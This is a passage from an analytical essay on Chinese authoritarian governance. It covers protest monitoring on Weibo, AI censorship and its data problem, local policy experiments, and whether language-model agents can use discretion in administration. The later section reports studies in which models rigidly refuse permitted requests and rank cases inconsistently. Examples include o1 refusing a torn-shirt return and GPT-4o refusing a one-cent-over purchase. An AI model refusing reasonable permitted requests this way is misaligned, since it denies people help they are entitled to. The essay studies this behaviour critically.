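A warning can still be very useful to a city. In 2013, some residents of Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration against a chemical plant on Saturday 4 May. The city government saw the posts and responded by declaring that weekend working days and requiring students to attend school. To do this, officials needed to know only the date, not what would have satisfied the residents. A few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. Two cities are too few to prove that the warning made the difference.

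### Why a ruler might leave critics online

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that freer media can benefit a dictator by helping him hold bureaucrats to account. They expected rulers of oil-rich countries to tolerate less media freedom because those rulers depend less on competent officials. Qin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to China, where local politicians control the local press and internal reports but national leaders regulate social media.

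Their evidence on corruption is weaker than it first looks. They compared 200 officials who later faced corruption charges with 480 similar officials who did not. If the centre had investigated every official accused of corruption in at least one early post, it would have investigated 192 people, of whom 67, or 35 percent, were later charged. But 29 percent of the whole sample were later charged, so the rule did little better than picking names at random. The number of posts was more informative. Two to seven months before the charge, the officials later charged averaged 3.9 posts linking them to corruption, against 0.4 for the others. Censors could account for part of that difference if they stop protecting an official who has already lost favour.

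Leaving Weibo open could give the government a day's notice of a protest, but it also led to more protests. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same economists, Qin, Strömberg and Wu, found that Weibo spread protests and strikes from city to city despite censorship. It also spread them from one cause to another, for example from corruption to pollution.

### The authoritarian data problem

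People discussed protests fairly openly on Weibo in those years. Users who did kept posting about as much as everyone else, which suggests few lost their accounts. If a government punishes such posts more often, people write fewer of them, and the government has less data to train its software on. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

Yang tested AI censorship in an experiment that used 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score how politically sensitive posts were, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the AI censored less accurately where there was more repression, and that the problem was worst during political crises. Farrell writes that more data from inside China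 hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter made the model significantly more accurate.

Suppose workers learn that posts containing the word "strike" disappear, so they write that they are "going for a walk" on Monday. A model trained on old posts has thousands of examples in which the phrase meant an ordinary walk. Another million posts from the same platform would mostly add more of these, whereas people on Twitter might say outright what the walk is for. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people "reveal their true preferences" in a crisis. The model would then have to process language that was rare in its training data.

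The experiment measured whether software could recognise posts to censor, not whether it could forecast unrest. An early-warning system has the same difficulty interpreting the walk, but if 3,000 workers at one factory announce one on the same evening, a program can detect the surge even if it can't interpret the posts. Censorship doesn't have to destroy the information either, since a platform can record a post before deleting it, but the government does lose what people decide not to write.

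Researchers and activists disagree about how much foreign data can help. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that coded speech on Weibo may not resemble what people write on Western platforms, and cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and has reason to hope that censorship fails. Still, Law's account is compatible with Yang's result, because foreign data could improve a model without fully correcting its bias.

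Current language models may have narrowed the problem since Yang's experiment. A model trained on text from many countries has learned from a great deal of uncensored argument, and can use the rest of a conversation to guess that "a walk" means a strike. But Chinese-language models draw heavily on text that the government has shaped. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, against 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. A 2025 national standard described by Ryan and colleagues also requires providers of generative AI to exclude any training source with more than 5 percent "illegal or undesirable information".

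These rules can hinder the government's own work. Molly Roberts, a political scientist whom Truex interviewed alongside Pan, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. An agency that used such a model to summarise angry posts might get no summary of the angriest ones. The state could build models without these restrictions but would still have to train them on what people dared to write.

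Farrell argues that weaknesses of this kind can reinforce each other. Suppose officials under-report unrest in their own county, so a model trained on their reports rates it as calm. The centre then sends fewer analysts there, they find fewer problems, and the next version of the model rates the county as even calmer. This can also happen in a democracy, but there a newspaper or opposition politician is more likely to point out the mistake. Farrell made this argument with two colleagues before Yang's results appeared, and describes their original claims as plausible rather than proven. Yang's experiment supports the part about self-censorship, but Yang did not follow a system through several rounds of retraining.

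### Ten threats among a million people

Besides their example of one threat in ten thousand people, Anastasopoulos and Lian give a more extreme one with ten real threats in a million. A system that correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of harmless people would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

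This assumes that the police scan everyone once and treat all flags alike. If they scan people every week and the errors are new each time, they get another 10,000 false alarms with each scan. A stricter setting doesn't resolve the calibration dilemma. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless people and catches only six of the ten threats, the police get about 1,000 false alarms and miss four threats.

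A second check makes a large difference if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. If it is also 99 percent accurate, it confirms 1 percent of the false alarms:

| | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| After three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

A second model that checks the same posts will often repeat the first one's mistakes, because both will classify a furious joke as a threat. If the second model confirmed 30 percent of the first one's 10,000 false alarms, 3,000 harmless people would still be flagged.

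A person who visits someone at home has different information from the software, so the visitor's mistakes are closer to independent of the software's. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human checks create a bottleneck. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 flags would take about 1,670 hours. That is manageable once, but a weekly scan would need about 42 full-time staff. The visitor may also be afraid to disagree with the software, as officials in Xinjiang had reason to be.

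The Weibo strike alarm was right about as rarely as this imaginary system, yet Qin and colleagues considered it useful. A false strike alarm took little more than a minute to read, whereas a false flag on a person could lead to a detention and an angry family. A ruler can accept thousands of false alarms if they only tell someone where to look. The dilemma is much harsher when software acts on the alarm directly, or when officials treat every flag as an order.

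### What an informant can hear

A human informant avoids some of these problems. A grid worker who eats at the same noodle stall as the factory's workers might hear that they plan to stop work on Monday, even if none of them has posted about it online. She can also tell a man who complains about his boss every week from a quiet one who has started collecting phone numbers.

The workers may not be much safer if they organise in private messages. Law describes a WeChat user whose joke to a colleague about Xi Jinping's remarks on living to 150 never arrived. Software can evidently screen some private chats, although it has to recognise what people mean, and it can't pick up a conversation at a noodle stall where nobody is using a phone.

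The grid worker may still withhold bad news to protect herself, whereas an online monitor working for the centre has less to fear from reporting it. The two sources fail for partly different reasons, so a ruler gains from having both. If each caught 60 percent of coming strikes and their failures were independent, together they would catch 84 percent. A harsh crackdown would reduce this advantage, since people who are afraid to post may be equally afraid to talk to a neighbour who reports to the government through an app.

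### The protests of November 2022

The protests against COVID-19 restrictions would be a good test of both online monitors and local officials as sources of warning, but there is no public record of a warning from either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these sources missed the anger or reported it to leaders who ignored it.

The leadership had begun to ease its rules before the protests spread. It may have acted on reports of public anger, but rising case numbers and a weak economy would also explain the decision. A good monitoring system might have shown that people were angry enough to protest after a single accident, though none could have predicted the fire in Urumqi.

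The protesters' blank sheets of paper are somewhat better evidence of what is hard for software to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the sheets signalled dissent without any forbidden words, and Law cites them as an example of a new kind of protest to which the government can be slow to react. A filter trained on banned slogans has nothing to match on a blank sheet, but a local official in the street would have understood it at once. By then, however, people were already protesting, so it was too late for an early warning.

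## Local policy experiments and the officials who run them

Monitoring software can show a ruler that street vendors are angry, but it can't invent a better licensing rule. In China, new policies have often begun with local officials who tried them in their own areas, sometimes illegally, before the central government adopted them. How much a ruler would lose by automating these officials' work depends on how much the central government learns from their trials.

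### Experimentation under hierarchy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann describes Chinese policymaking as a process in which local governments try out policies, the central government selects the ones it likes, and the successes spread nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) traces this practice to the 1940s, when the Communist Party carried out land reform region by region because it couldn't manage every region at once.

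A trial now usually starts when a ministry issues guidelines and picks a few provinces, cities or counties as "experimentation points". Each publishes its own plan. If the ministry likes the results, it promotes some of the sites as models and then issues a national policy. Otherwise the trial stops expanding, and the government rarely announces that it has failed.

Chen, Li and Zhu (2025) argue in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* that this account overstates the centre's control. Many important reforms after 1978 began before the centre approved them, and some began after it had forbidden them.

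### How household farming became legal

Until the late 1970s, Chinese villagers farmed collectively and shared the proceeds, so a family that worked harder gained little by it. Under household farming, the collective contracted a plot to each family, which delivered a fixed quota and kept whatever else it grew. In about four years, the government went from treating this practice as a crime to making it national policy.

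1. **Breach.** The party leadership banned household farming in 1978, but some farmers in Anhui, a province that had suffered terribly in the famine, divided up their land anyway. In the best-known case, eighteen households in the village of Xiaogang did so under a secret agreement.
2. **Tolerance.** Anhui's leader, Wan Li, and his counterpart in Sichuan, Zhao Ziyang, saw that the system raised output and let villages continue. In September 1979 the Central Committee again prohibited dividing land for individual farming.
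3. **Partial consent.** In September 1980 a central document allowed it in poor and remote areas, and wherever it was already working.
4. **National policy.** The party's first policy document of 1982 made it the basis of Chinese agriculture. It entered the constitution in 1993.

Chen and colleagues traced the spread of household farming using more than 1.8 million events extracted from county gazetteers, which are official local chronicles. About 10 percent of counties had some household farming in 1978, and nearly 70 percent did by 1980. Full approval in 1982 made little difference to the trend. These figures may overstate how early the practice spread, because a single event anywhere in a county counts, and because most of the chronicles for those years were published in the 1990s, when a county could be proud of having broken the rule early. Even so, the pattern differs sharply from that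 of the 1994 tax-sharing reform, which the centre designed. The chronicles contain no record of that reform before official trials began in 1992, but nearly half of all counties had recorded it by 1994.

Deng Xiaoping later called household farming an invention of the farmers. Local officials contributed by tolerating it for several harvests, which gave the central government results to examine when it reconsidered the ban.

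Officials seem to have taken such risks mostly where the central government was paying little attention. Counties far from a railway were more likely to start bottom-up reforms, while population, education and output made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues also tracked visits by members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership. Counties that pioneered bottom-up reforms received fewer visits before and during the reform than counties with centrally sponsored trials, but visits increased afterwards. If a system let the central government watch every county equally closely, officials would lose the protection that this lack of attention gave them.

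People remember Anhui's experiment partly because it worked, but some local experiments did not last. In the 1980s, some places gave depositors control of their rural financial institutions, and the central government reversed this in the 1990s.

### Why official trials look better than they are

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started between 1980 and 2020. About 54 percent led to a national policy. The central government dropped the rest, so the trials had some influence on its decisions, but they gave it a distorted picture.

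In 81 percent of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part, although the national planning agency's guidance asks for representative sites. Ambitious local leaders sought out trials, and ministers favoured places they knew. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry assigned 29 percent more experiments to that province. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicting incentives within the government explain nearly half of the bias towards richer sites.

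Local officials also tried harder than usual during trials. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant area by about 5 percent, and by more where leaders had better promotion prospects. Counties that had not taken part in a trial didn't increase their spending in the same way when the policy went national. Officials who took part in a successful trial had a 22 percent higher chance of promotion, but those who took part in a failed one did not.

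Suppose a policy adds 2 percent to output in a rich county and nothing in a poor one, and half of all counties are rich. The true average effect is 1 percent. If eight of the ten trial sites are rich, and extra spending at each site adds another 0.5 percent, the trial will show an average effect of 2.1 percent.

The central government could correct for this if it knew how, but it evidently didn't do so fully. Some trial counties received windfalls from land sales, unrelated to the policy on trial, because they had land that was easy to build on and interest rates changed. Yet if a site's land revenue doubled, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Wang and Yang estimate that effects on economic growth were 74 percent smaller after policies spread beyond the trial sites.

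In one case the central government seems to have avoided generalising from unrepresentative trial sites, though it took more than a decade. The trial let provinces manage county finances directly. It began in rich counties, which grew faster as a result, but poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang project that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. The government ended the trial in 2015, after it had reached over 1,100 counties, without extending it to the rest of the country.

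The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the main findings on site selection, extra effort and the centre's faulty learning. The data leave out local trials that never reached the centre, and Wang and Yang don't claim that China would have done better without experiments.

### The decline of local initiative

The number of new central experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Over the same period, local governments became less likely to act on their own ideas. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) identified 115,679 distinct policies in 3.7 million documents and traced where each began and who copied it.

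They also scored local leaders on innovation. For each policy that did not come from the centre, they divided the number of prefectures that eventually adopted it by the leader's place in the order of adoption, and then averaged the results. If 100 prefectures adopted a policy, the first leader to adopt it would score 100 for that policy and the tenth would score 10. They scored compliance the same way, using policies that came from the centre.

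| | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prefecture's policies that came from or had the backing of the centre | about 30% | 42% |
| Prefectures adopting a typical central policy within three years | about 10 | nearly 30 |
| Prefectures adopting a typical local policy within three years | about 5 | about 5 |
| Higher chance of promotion for a leader one standard deviation more innovative | 8.2% | no clear effect |
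| Higher chance of promotion for a leader one standard deviation more compliant | no clear effect | 7.8% |

Local policy experimentation in China changed after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. He had been an innovator himself as party secretary of Zhejiang, which ranked first among all provinces on the innovation score during his tenure. As national leader, he set up central groups to direct policy in particular fields, and local initiative in those fields then declined. According to ChinaFile's *What Does Xi Jinping’s Top-Down Leadership Mean for Innovation in China?*, local governments now need approval from above to launch an experiment. Wan Li would have been very unlikely to get such approval, because the Central Committee had just banned what he wanted to try.

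Fear may also have discouraged officials from experimenting. Asia Society's *The End of Experimentation and Aspiration in Xi Jinping’s China* argues that centralization and the anti-corruption campaign threaten local trial and error, and could paralyse local governments. But Luo and colleagues found no link, before or after 2013, between how innovative leaders were and whether they were investigated for corruption. This suggests that experimenting was less risky than officials feared, although those with the most to hide may have stopped first.

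The leadership has tried to reassure local officials. In January 2016 Xi told the party to distinguish honest mistakes from misconduct, and a central document of May 2018 repeated the distinction. It excuses errors in exploratory trials where superiors have set no clear limits, but not officials who carry on after superiors have expressly forbidden something. Household farming was expressly forbidden in 1979, so the rule would not have protected officials in Anhui.

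Interviews with policymakers support the evidence from the documents. Teets, Hasmath and Lewis (2017), in *The Incentive to Innovate?*, found an overall reduction in innovation and concluded that possible solutions were not spreading beyond the local level. Their sample did not cover less developed areas, which may matter because earlier reforms often began in remote counties. Teets and Hasmath (2020), in *The Evolution of Policy Experimentation in China*, found that some experimentation continued, which they attribute partly to officials' personalities.

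*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* draws on two city-level schemes to attract foreign investment, and disputes that experimentation has necessarily declined. According to the paper, local governments used to choose whether to experiment, but the centre now pushes them to do so. Both views could be right if officials run as many trials as they must but choose safe ones, since an official who has to produce an innovation by a deadline will probably avoid any that could end her career.

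Luo and colleagues tried to estimate the losses from centralization by studying policies that promote particular industries. They judged how well an industry suited a place by whether the place already had the suppliers the industry needs and whether investors had been putting money into that industry there. Industries that the centre promoted suited the places that adopted them 18 to 22 percent less well than industries promoted without central involvement. After 2013, for example, central directives spread wind farms to provinces with little wind.

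Centralization did help good ideas spread. Local leaders competing for the same promotions tended not to copy each other, but they could copy the centre without helping a rival. However, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), summarising the study, put the costs at more than four times the benefits, with about 400 billion yuan in lost output. The calculation is rough, and the measure of suitability favours industries that already exist, so a central plan to start a new industry in a poor province would look unsuitable even if it was a good idea.

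All of this can be explained without software. The change in promotions began in 2013, seven years before the health codes, and a ruler can discourage local ideas through personnel decisions alone.

### Planned trials and broken rules

Automated administration would make it harder still for officials to depart from central policy on their own initiative. Chinese household registration ties people's access to many services to one place, and migrants usually had only temporary status where they worked. Some local governments invented an intermediate status, which the police marked with a blue stamp. It lasted for some years before the central government phased it out. With paper records, adding this status took little more than a new stamp. If the central government's software had allowed only "permanent" and "temporary", local officials could not have recorded it.

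But the same software would make planned trials much cheaper, and could correct much of what went wrong in the ones that Wang and Yang studied. Suppose the central government runs the system that fines street vendors in all 2,800 counties, and wants to know whether a warning before the first fine would prevent fights with inspectors. It could add the warning in 1,400 counties picked at random, so that ambitious leaders and friendly ministers can't influence which counties are chosen. If county officials don't know which group they are in, they have no reason to try harder for the trial, and the difference in the number of fights between the two groups shows the warning's average effect across the country.

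The large number of counties would also make the result precise. If the yearly number of fights per county has a standard deviation of five, then with 1,400 counties in each group the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/1,400), or about 0.19. The trial would very probably detect a fall of 0.6 fights per county. With only ten counties in each group, the standard error would be 2.2, and even a fall of four could be due to chance.

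A policy may work less well at scale than it did in a randomized trial. Wang and Yang cite research on "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how governments deal with people. That research found smaller effects at scale because the intervention and its setting had changed. The centre would also need officials to report fights honestly. If officials in both groups hid half of them, the trial would still show which rule was better but would understate the difference.

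A randomized trial can show which of several known options works best, but someone has to propose those options first. No planner had thought of the blue stamp. Household farming was a known option, but the leaders had forbidden it, so no ministry would have included it in even a cheap trial. They changed their minds because of evidence from people who broke the rule and officials who let them.

A ruler could try to automate administration and keep local experimentation by exempting some counties from the software. It would be better to choose the counties at random, since ministers and local leaders would otherwise lobby over the choice, as they do over trial sites. Most of the exempted officials would probably devise no new policies, and some would use their freedom to collect money from vendors. The few with a good idea would still have little reason to try it if promotion depended on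 carrying out Beijing's orders.

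## Whether language-model agents can exercise discretion

Household farming survived its first years because officials in Anhui knowingly let villagers break a rule. The software behind China's health codes and blacklists could not have done that, because it applied the conditions people had written into it. A language-model agent could in principle read a case and conclude that a rule does not fit. To do this well in the bus station case, it would need information about the factory closure and the hot-tempered brothers. It would also have to refrain from issuing forty lawful fines, and reach the same conclusion if run again the next day.

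### What governments use agents for

By March 2026 several Chinese cities had installed agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model operate other software. According to Zhang Jiahao of the news service ECNS, Yixing in Jiangsu province uses its agent to process documents, coordinate departments and analyse public feedback. Shaoxing in Zhejiang uses an agent for compliance checks and workflow planning. An assistant in Huizhou, Guangdong, directs residents to the right online service. The industry ministry has warned that such systems could leak data or give intruders access.

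On 2 December 2026 China's housing ministry and other authorities issued guidelines on using AI in city management. Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) reports that the guidelines promise support for specialised models and agents, and call for datasets on housing, construction supervision and municipal facilities. China aims to complete a number of flagship projects by 2030.

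Most of this is clerical work around a decision, but one system in Fuyang, Anhui, deals directly with street vendors. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes cameras there that detect unlicensed vending and play a reminder through a loudspeaker. If the vendor stays, the system assigns the case to a nearby officer. The officer can still decide what to do on arrival, but because she now has an open case, she has to explain letting the vendor stay.

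Chinese rules formally require a person to make the decision. The Supreme People's Court stated in December 2022 that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced it becomes, and guidance for government departments from October 2025 gives large models a supporting role. In practice, a busy official may still approve whatever the software recommends. If she has to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, and rejecting one is riskier for her than approving it.

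Abu Dhabi, a Gulf monarchy, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) in its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 to create what it calls the world's first fully AI-native government. That goal gives little indication of who will handle unusual cases.

### Whether the relevant facts reach the agent

Agents' one large advantage over officials is that they can read everything. Beijing's hotline sent out 9.4 million work orders in 2025. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 390 people a year of full-time work. An agent could read them in far less time and notice that the shopkeeper's complaint about carts, a wage claim from the toy factory and a report of shouting outside the inspectors' office all concern the same street.

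*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested whether a model running on local computers could pick out the relevant notes in child-welfare cases. The model agreed less with human judgement as cases became longer and more complex. Relevance depended on how a family's circumstances had changed and how caseworkers interpreted the family's surroundings. For example, a note that a grandmother has moved out seems trivial unless the reader knows she collected the children from school. The study supports leaving the final judgement to caseworkers, though a larger model might have done better.

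An agent can also ask questions. Unlike the health code form, it could ask someone with a stuffy nose when the symptom started and whether they had an allergy. It could call all forty vendors in an afternoon, speak to them in their own dialects, and ask what they would do if the city cleared the street. This would recover much of the unwritten knowledge that people could easily put into words.

However, the vendors might not answer honestly, because they have no licences and the caller works for the state and records every word. The authoritarian data problem applies to these conversations as it does to posts. The official by the bus station learned about the brothers because she had been buying noodles there for years and had never fined anyone. An agent could acquire a similar reputation only if the state consistently did not use what people told it, which would be a hard promise for an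 autocracy to keep.

### Whether it departs from a rule when it should

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) ran the most direct test of how models handle exceptions, in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a case that breaks it, and varied the seriousness of the breach over six levels. In December 2024 they gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States. They also gave them to 13 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all 13.

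In one scenario, a family's income is a dollar above the limit for welfare benefits. Of the people asked, 79.1 percent approved the benefits anyway, while the models mostly refused. In another, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. About 73 percent of people accepted the return, but o1 refused because the shirt was not in its original condition.

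People also adjusted to the size of the breach, which the models rarely did. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6 percent of people refused to deliver, but 59.6 percent agreed when he lived a hundredth of a mile outside it. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, and less often than the more flexible Gemini models in 48.

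Asking the models to reason harder didn't help much. When told to weigh consequences, GPT-4o still refused to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over the friend's limit, because the friend might be upset. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

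| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Tuned on people's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Tuned on people's explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Tuned on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o needed 50 explanations per scenario to achieve this, while Gemini needed 303. The figures for the tuned GPT-4o come from four or five of the ten scenarios, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. The last row matters most for administration because it suggests that a model can learn something general about when to bend a rule. A further check indicated that the tuned models had not simply learned to refuse less often.

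But the people in the study risked nothing by being generous. A real benefits officer who pays a family over the limit is spending public money without authority, and if she excuses a family that is one dollar over, a family that is two dollars over will ask why she can't excuse them too. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than lay people, and that rigidity is sometimes preferable.

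A model's rigidity also depends on the scenarios and the instructions. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 conflicts between a rule and its purpose, and the untuned model gave the sensible answer in 16. A prompt that made it identify the rule's purpose and then classify the rule as a firm limit or a guideline raised this to 19. Khan wrote the scenarios and chose the right answers, and a difference of three could easily be chance. In the remaining case, the model refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, a decision many safety officers would support.

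### Whether a ruler would want a rigid judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges, using GPT-4o in place of the judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes trial. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, whereas GPT-4o responded to precedent, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

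In Posner and Saran's follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, newer models gave a similar result on the drier question of which state's law applies to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer in 100 percent of cases, against 52 percent for human judges. But the study counts any departure from a plain reading of the law as an error. Some of the law was a flexible standard that leaves judges room to choose, so some of their "errors" may have been lawful discretion.

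In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this consistency may be a weakness and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. An autocrat might well want them, because he has little use for a judge whose sympathy for a defendant can outweigh his instructions, and a court that gets the law right half the time looks to him like one that somebody can influence.

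His interests are different when strict enforcement causes trouble for him. He wants the wage protesters off the road by evening, which requires someone to break three rules. He would like an agent that bends rules to keep the peace, but not out of pity or for money. The fine-tuning results suggest that he could partly achieve this. If 50 explanations are enough to change when a model makes exceptions, the centre can write them itself. It could teach the agent to spare laid-off workers who sell socks but never a petitioner, or to excuse companies owned by the leader's relatives.

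Such an agent would be flexible, but it would depart from a rule where the people in the capital who wrote its examples expected the rule to fail. The county official can respond to failures she sees herself. The examples might cover the vendors but might not cover the next unforeseen case.

### Models released in 2026

Later tests cast doubt on the assumptions that models are always too rigid and that newer ones are always better. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) looked at exceptions written into the rule, where one exception can cancel another. For example, a vendor might need a licence unless she is over seventy, but the exemption might not apply if she sells cooked food. An agent that can't follow such a chain of exceptions will refuse people whom the law protects.

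In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues reran each of the other seven cases ten times, and it got all 70 runs wrong. In every failure, it rejected someone who qualified. Prompting it to watch for exemptions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

A month later most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same and nobody had announced a change. An agency therefore cannot tell from a test in March how the model will decide in April. Simpson and colleagues propose having a model translate the law into code once and then letting a fixed program apply it. They work for Aethis, a company that is developing such a program, so they have an interest in finding fault with the alternative. The program handles only exceptions that somebody has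 written down, so it is a better rule-based system but does not substitute for discretion.

Other recent models err in the opposite direction, by acting too readily. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions and counted how often each recommended something unsafe or committed too early. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in about 21 percent of 1,586 cases based on clinical guidelines, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the seven more cautious models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also matched the guidelines less often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Medicine differs from street trading, but a government that upgraded its agents could unintentionally change how readily they act, in every office on the same day.

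### Whether it treats similar cases alike

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models which homeless households in St. Louis should get scarce housing first, a decision that caseworkers there make every day. They used the answers that 1,584 single adults, families and young people had given to the city's questionnaires. The models compared households two at a time, and an algorithm turned these comparisons into a ranking. They ran the whole process twice for each model.

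The two rankings from the same model had little in common. Their correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders and about 0 for random ones, ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A family near the top on one run could be in the middle on the next, even though its file hadn't changed. The rankings also barely agreed with the city's official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22.

The study by Pokharel and colleagues is the weakest evidence in this area for judging current systems. To keep the data private, the researchers used only two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, both far behind what a government could install today. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, eight mostly larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, usually gave the same answer each time they saw the same pair. Some of the instability in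 the study's rankings may also come from the ranking method, which compared only about 40 percent of the possible pairs.

The official scores were not a good guide to what caseworkers did either. Among single adults, the main official score ranked a person who received intensive housing help above one who did not 69 percent of the time, and Llama's rankings did so about 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For families and young people, every method was close to guessing. Whether a flat was available probably mattered more than any score.

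Different models can each give consistent answers and still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems were asked whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. If two neighbouring cities bought different models, their residents could get opposite decisions under policies that no official had chosen.

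A model's interpretation of a legal text can also change over time. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, a researcher named Chen put more than 800,000 queries about the meaning of legal texts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and found the answers inconsistent over time. A government can partly avoid this by running a fixed version on its own machines, as Yixing could with its locally installed system, but it must then either go without improvements or retest everything after each update.

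Human officials are inconsistent too, as the 52 percent figure for judges suggests. But a ruler can run an agent on the same case a hundred times and measure how much its answers vary, which he can't do with a county official.

### How many exceptions to allow

An official can't make every exception she would like to, because each one uses up money or a superior's patience. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler 2026) treats exceptions as a limited budget. In the paper, a caseworker must by default give the better housing to the more vulnerable of two households, but she knows that the other household would sometimes benefit more. She can override the rule only a fixed number of times, so she has to decide whether to use an override now or save it for a case where it matters more.

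Suppose she has one override left and two weeks to use it. In half of all weeks the rule gives the best result, and in the other half an override would improve the result by 0 to 20 points, with every amount equally likely. If she waits until the last week, she can expect to gain 5 points, because an override helps half the time and then adds 10 points on average. She should therefore override this week only if the gain is above 5 points. With three weeks left, she has more chances of finding a better case, so the threshold rises to about 7.8 points.

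Pokharel, Das and Fowler prove that how often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size, because multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the value of waiting by ten. If most gains are small but a few are enormous, such as keeping a family out of immediate danger, she should save her overrides for the enormous ones. She should use them early and routinely if the gains are all fairly similar.

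Records from St. Louis loosely fit the model. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when housing places had just become free, as the model predicts. They also did so more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The records can't show whether caseworkers chose the right cases.

A government could give its agents a budget of this kind, such as 50 waived fines a month in each county, and require them to save the waivers for the cases where a fine would do the most harm. This resembles the cap on a biased official's choices in the delegation model, and would limit the damage if an agent were too generous. An agent could also calculate thresholds far more exactly than a caseworker does, but it would still have to estimate what each waiver is worth. In the bus station example, it would need to know about the brothers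 to do that.

A budget would also limit the damage when people learn what to tell the agent. Once one vendor discovers that mentioning a closed factory gets a fine cancelled, thousands of others can send the same story within a day. A local official knows who worked at the factory and can tell which vendors are lying.

### The same mistake in every county

A single model that decides cases everywhere also makes the same mistakes everywhere. Suppose a recession closes factories in all 2,800 of China's counties and urban districts, and the workers start selling things on the street. If the official in each place has a 20 percent chance of handling this badly, and their mistakes are independent, about 560 places will have trouble, and almost always between 500 and 620.

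Now suppose that one agent handles all 2,800 counties and has a 10 percent chance of misjudging this kind of case. On average that means trouble in 280 counties, half as many as before. But because it judges them all the same way, there is a 90 percent chance of no trouble and a 10 percent chance of trouble in every county at once. An autocrat can move police from quiet counties to 560 troubled ones, but not when every county is in trouble. He might therefore reasonably prefer the officials, even though they make twice as many mistakes on average.

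The example exaggerates the contrast, because officials' mistakes are also correlated. Local authorities across China were too strict with health codes at the same time because they all feared the same punishment. An agent's mistakes also vary somewhat with the details of each case, and the centre can correct one model much faster than it can retrain thousands of officials. In the Foshan traffic case, however, the obstacle to correction was that nobody with authority over the cameras was looking for a mistake.

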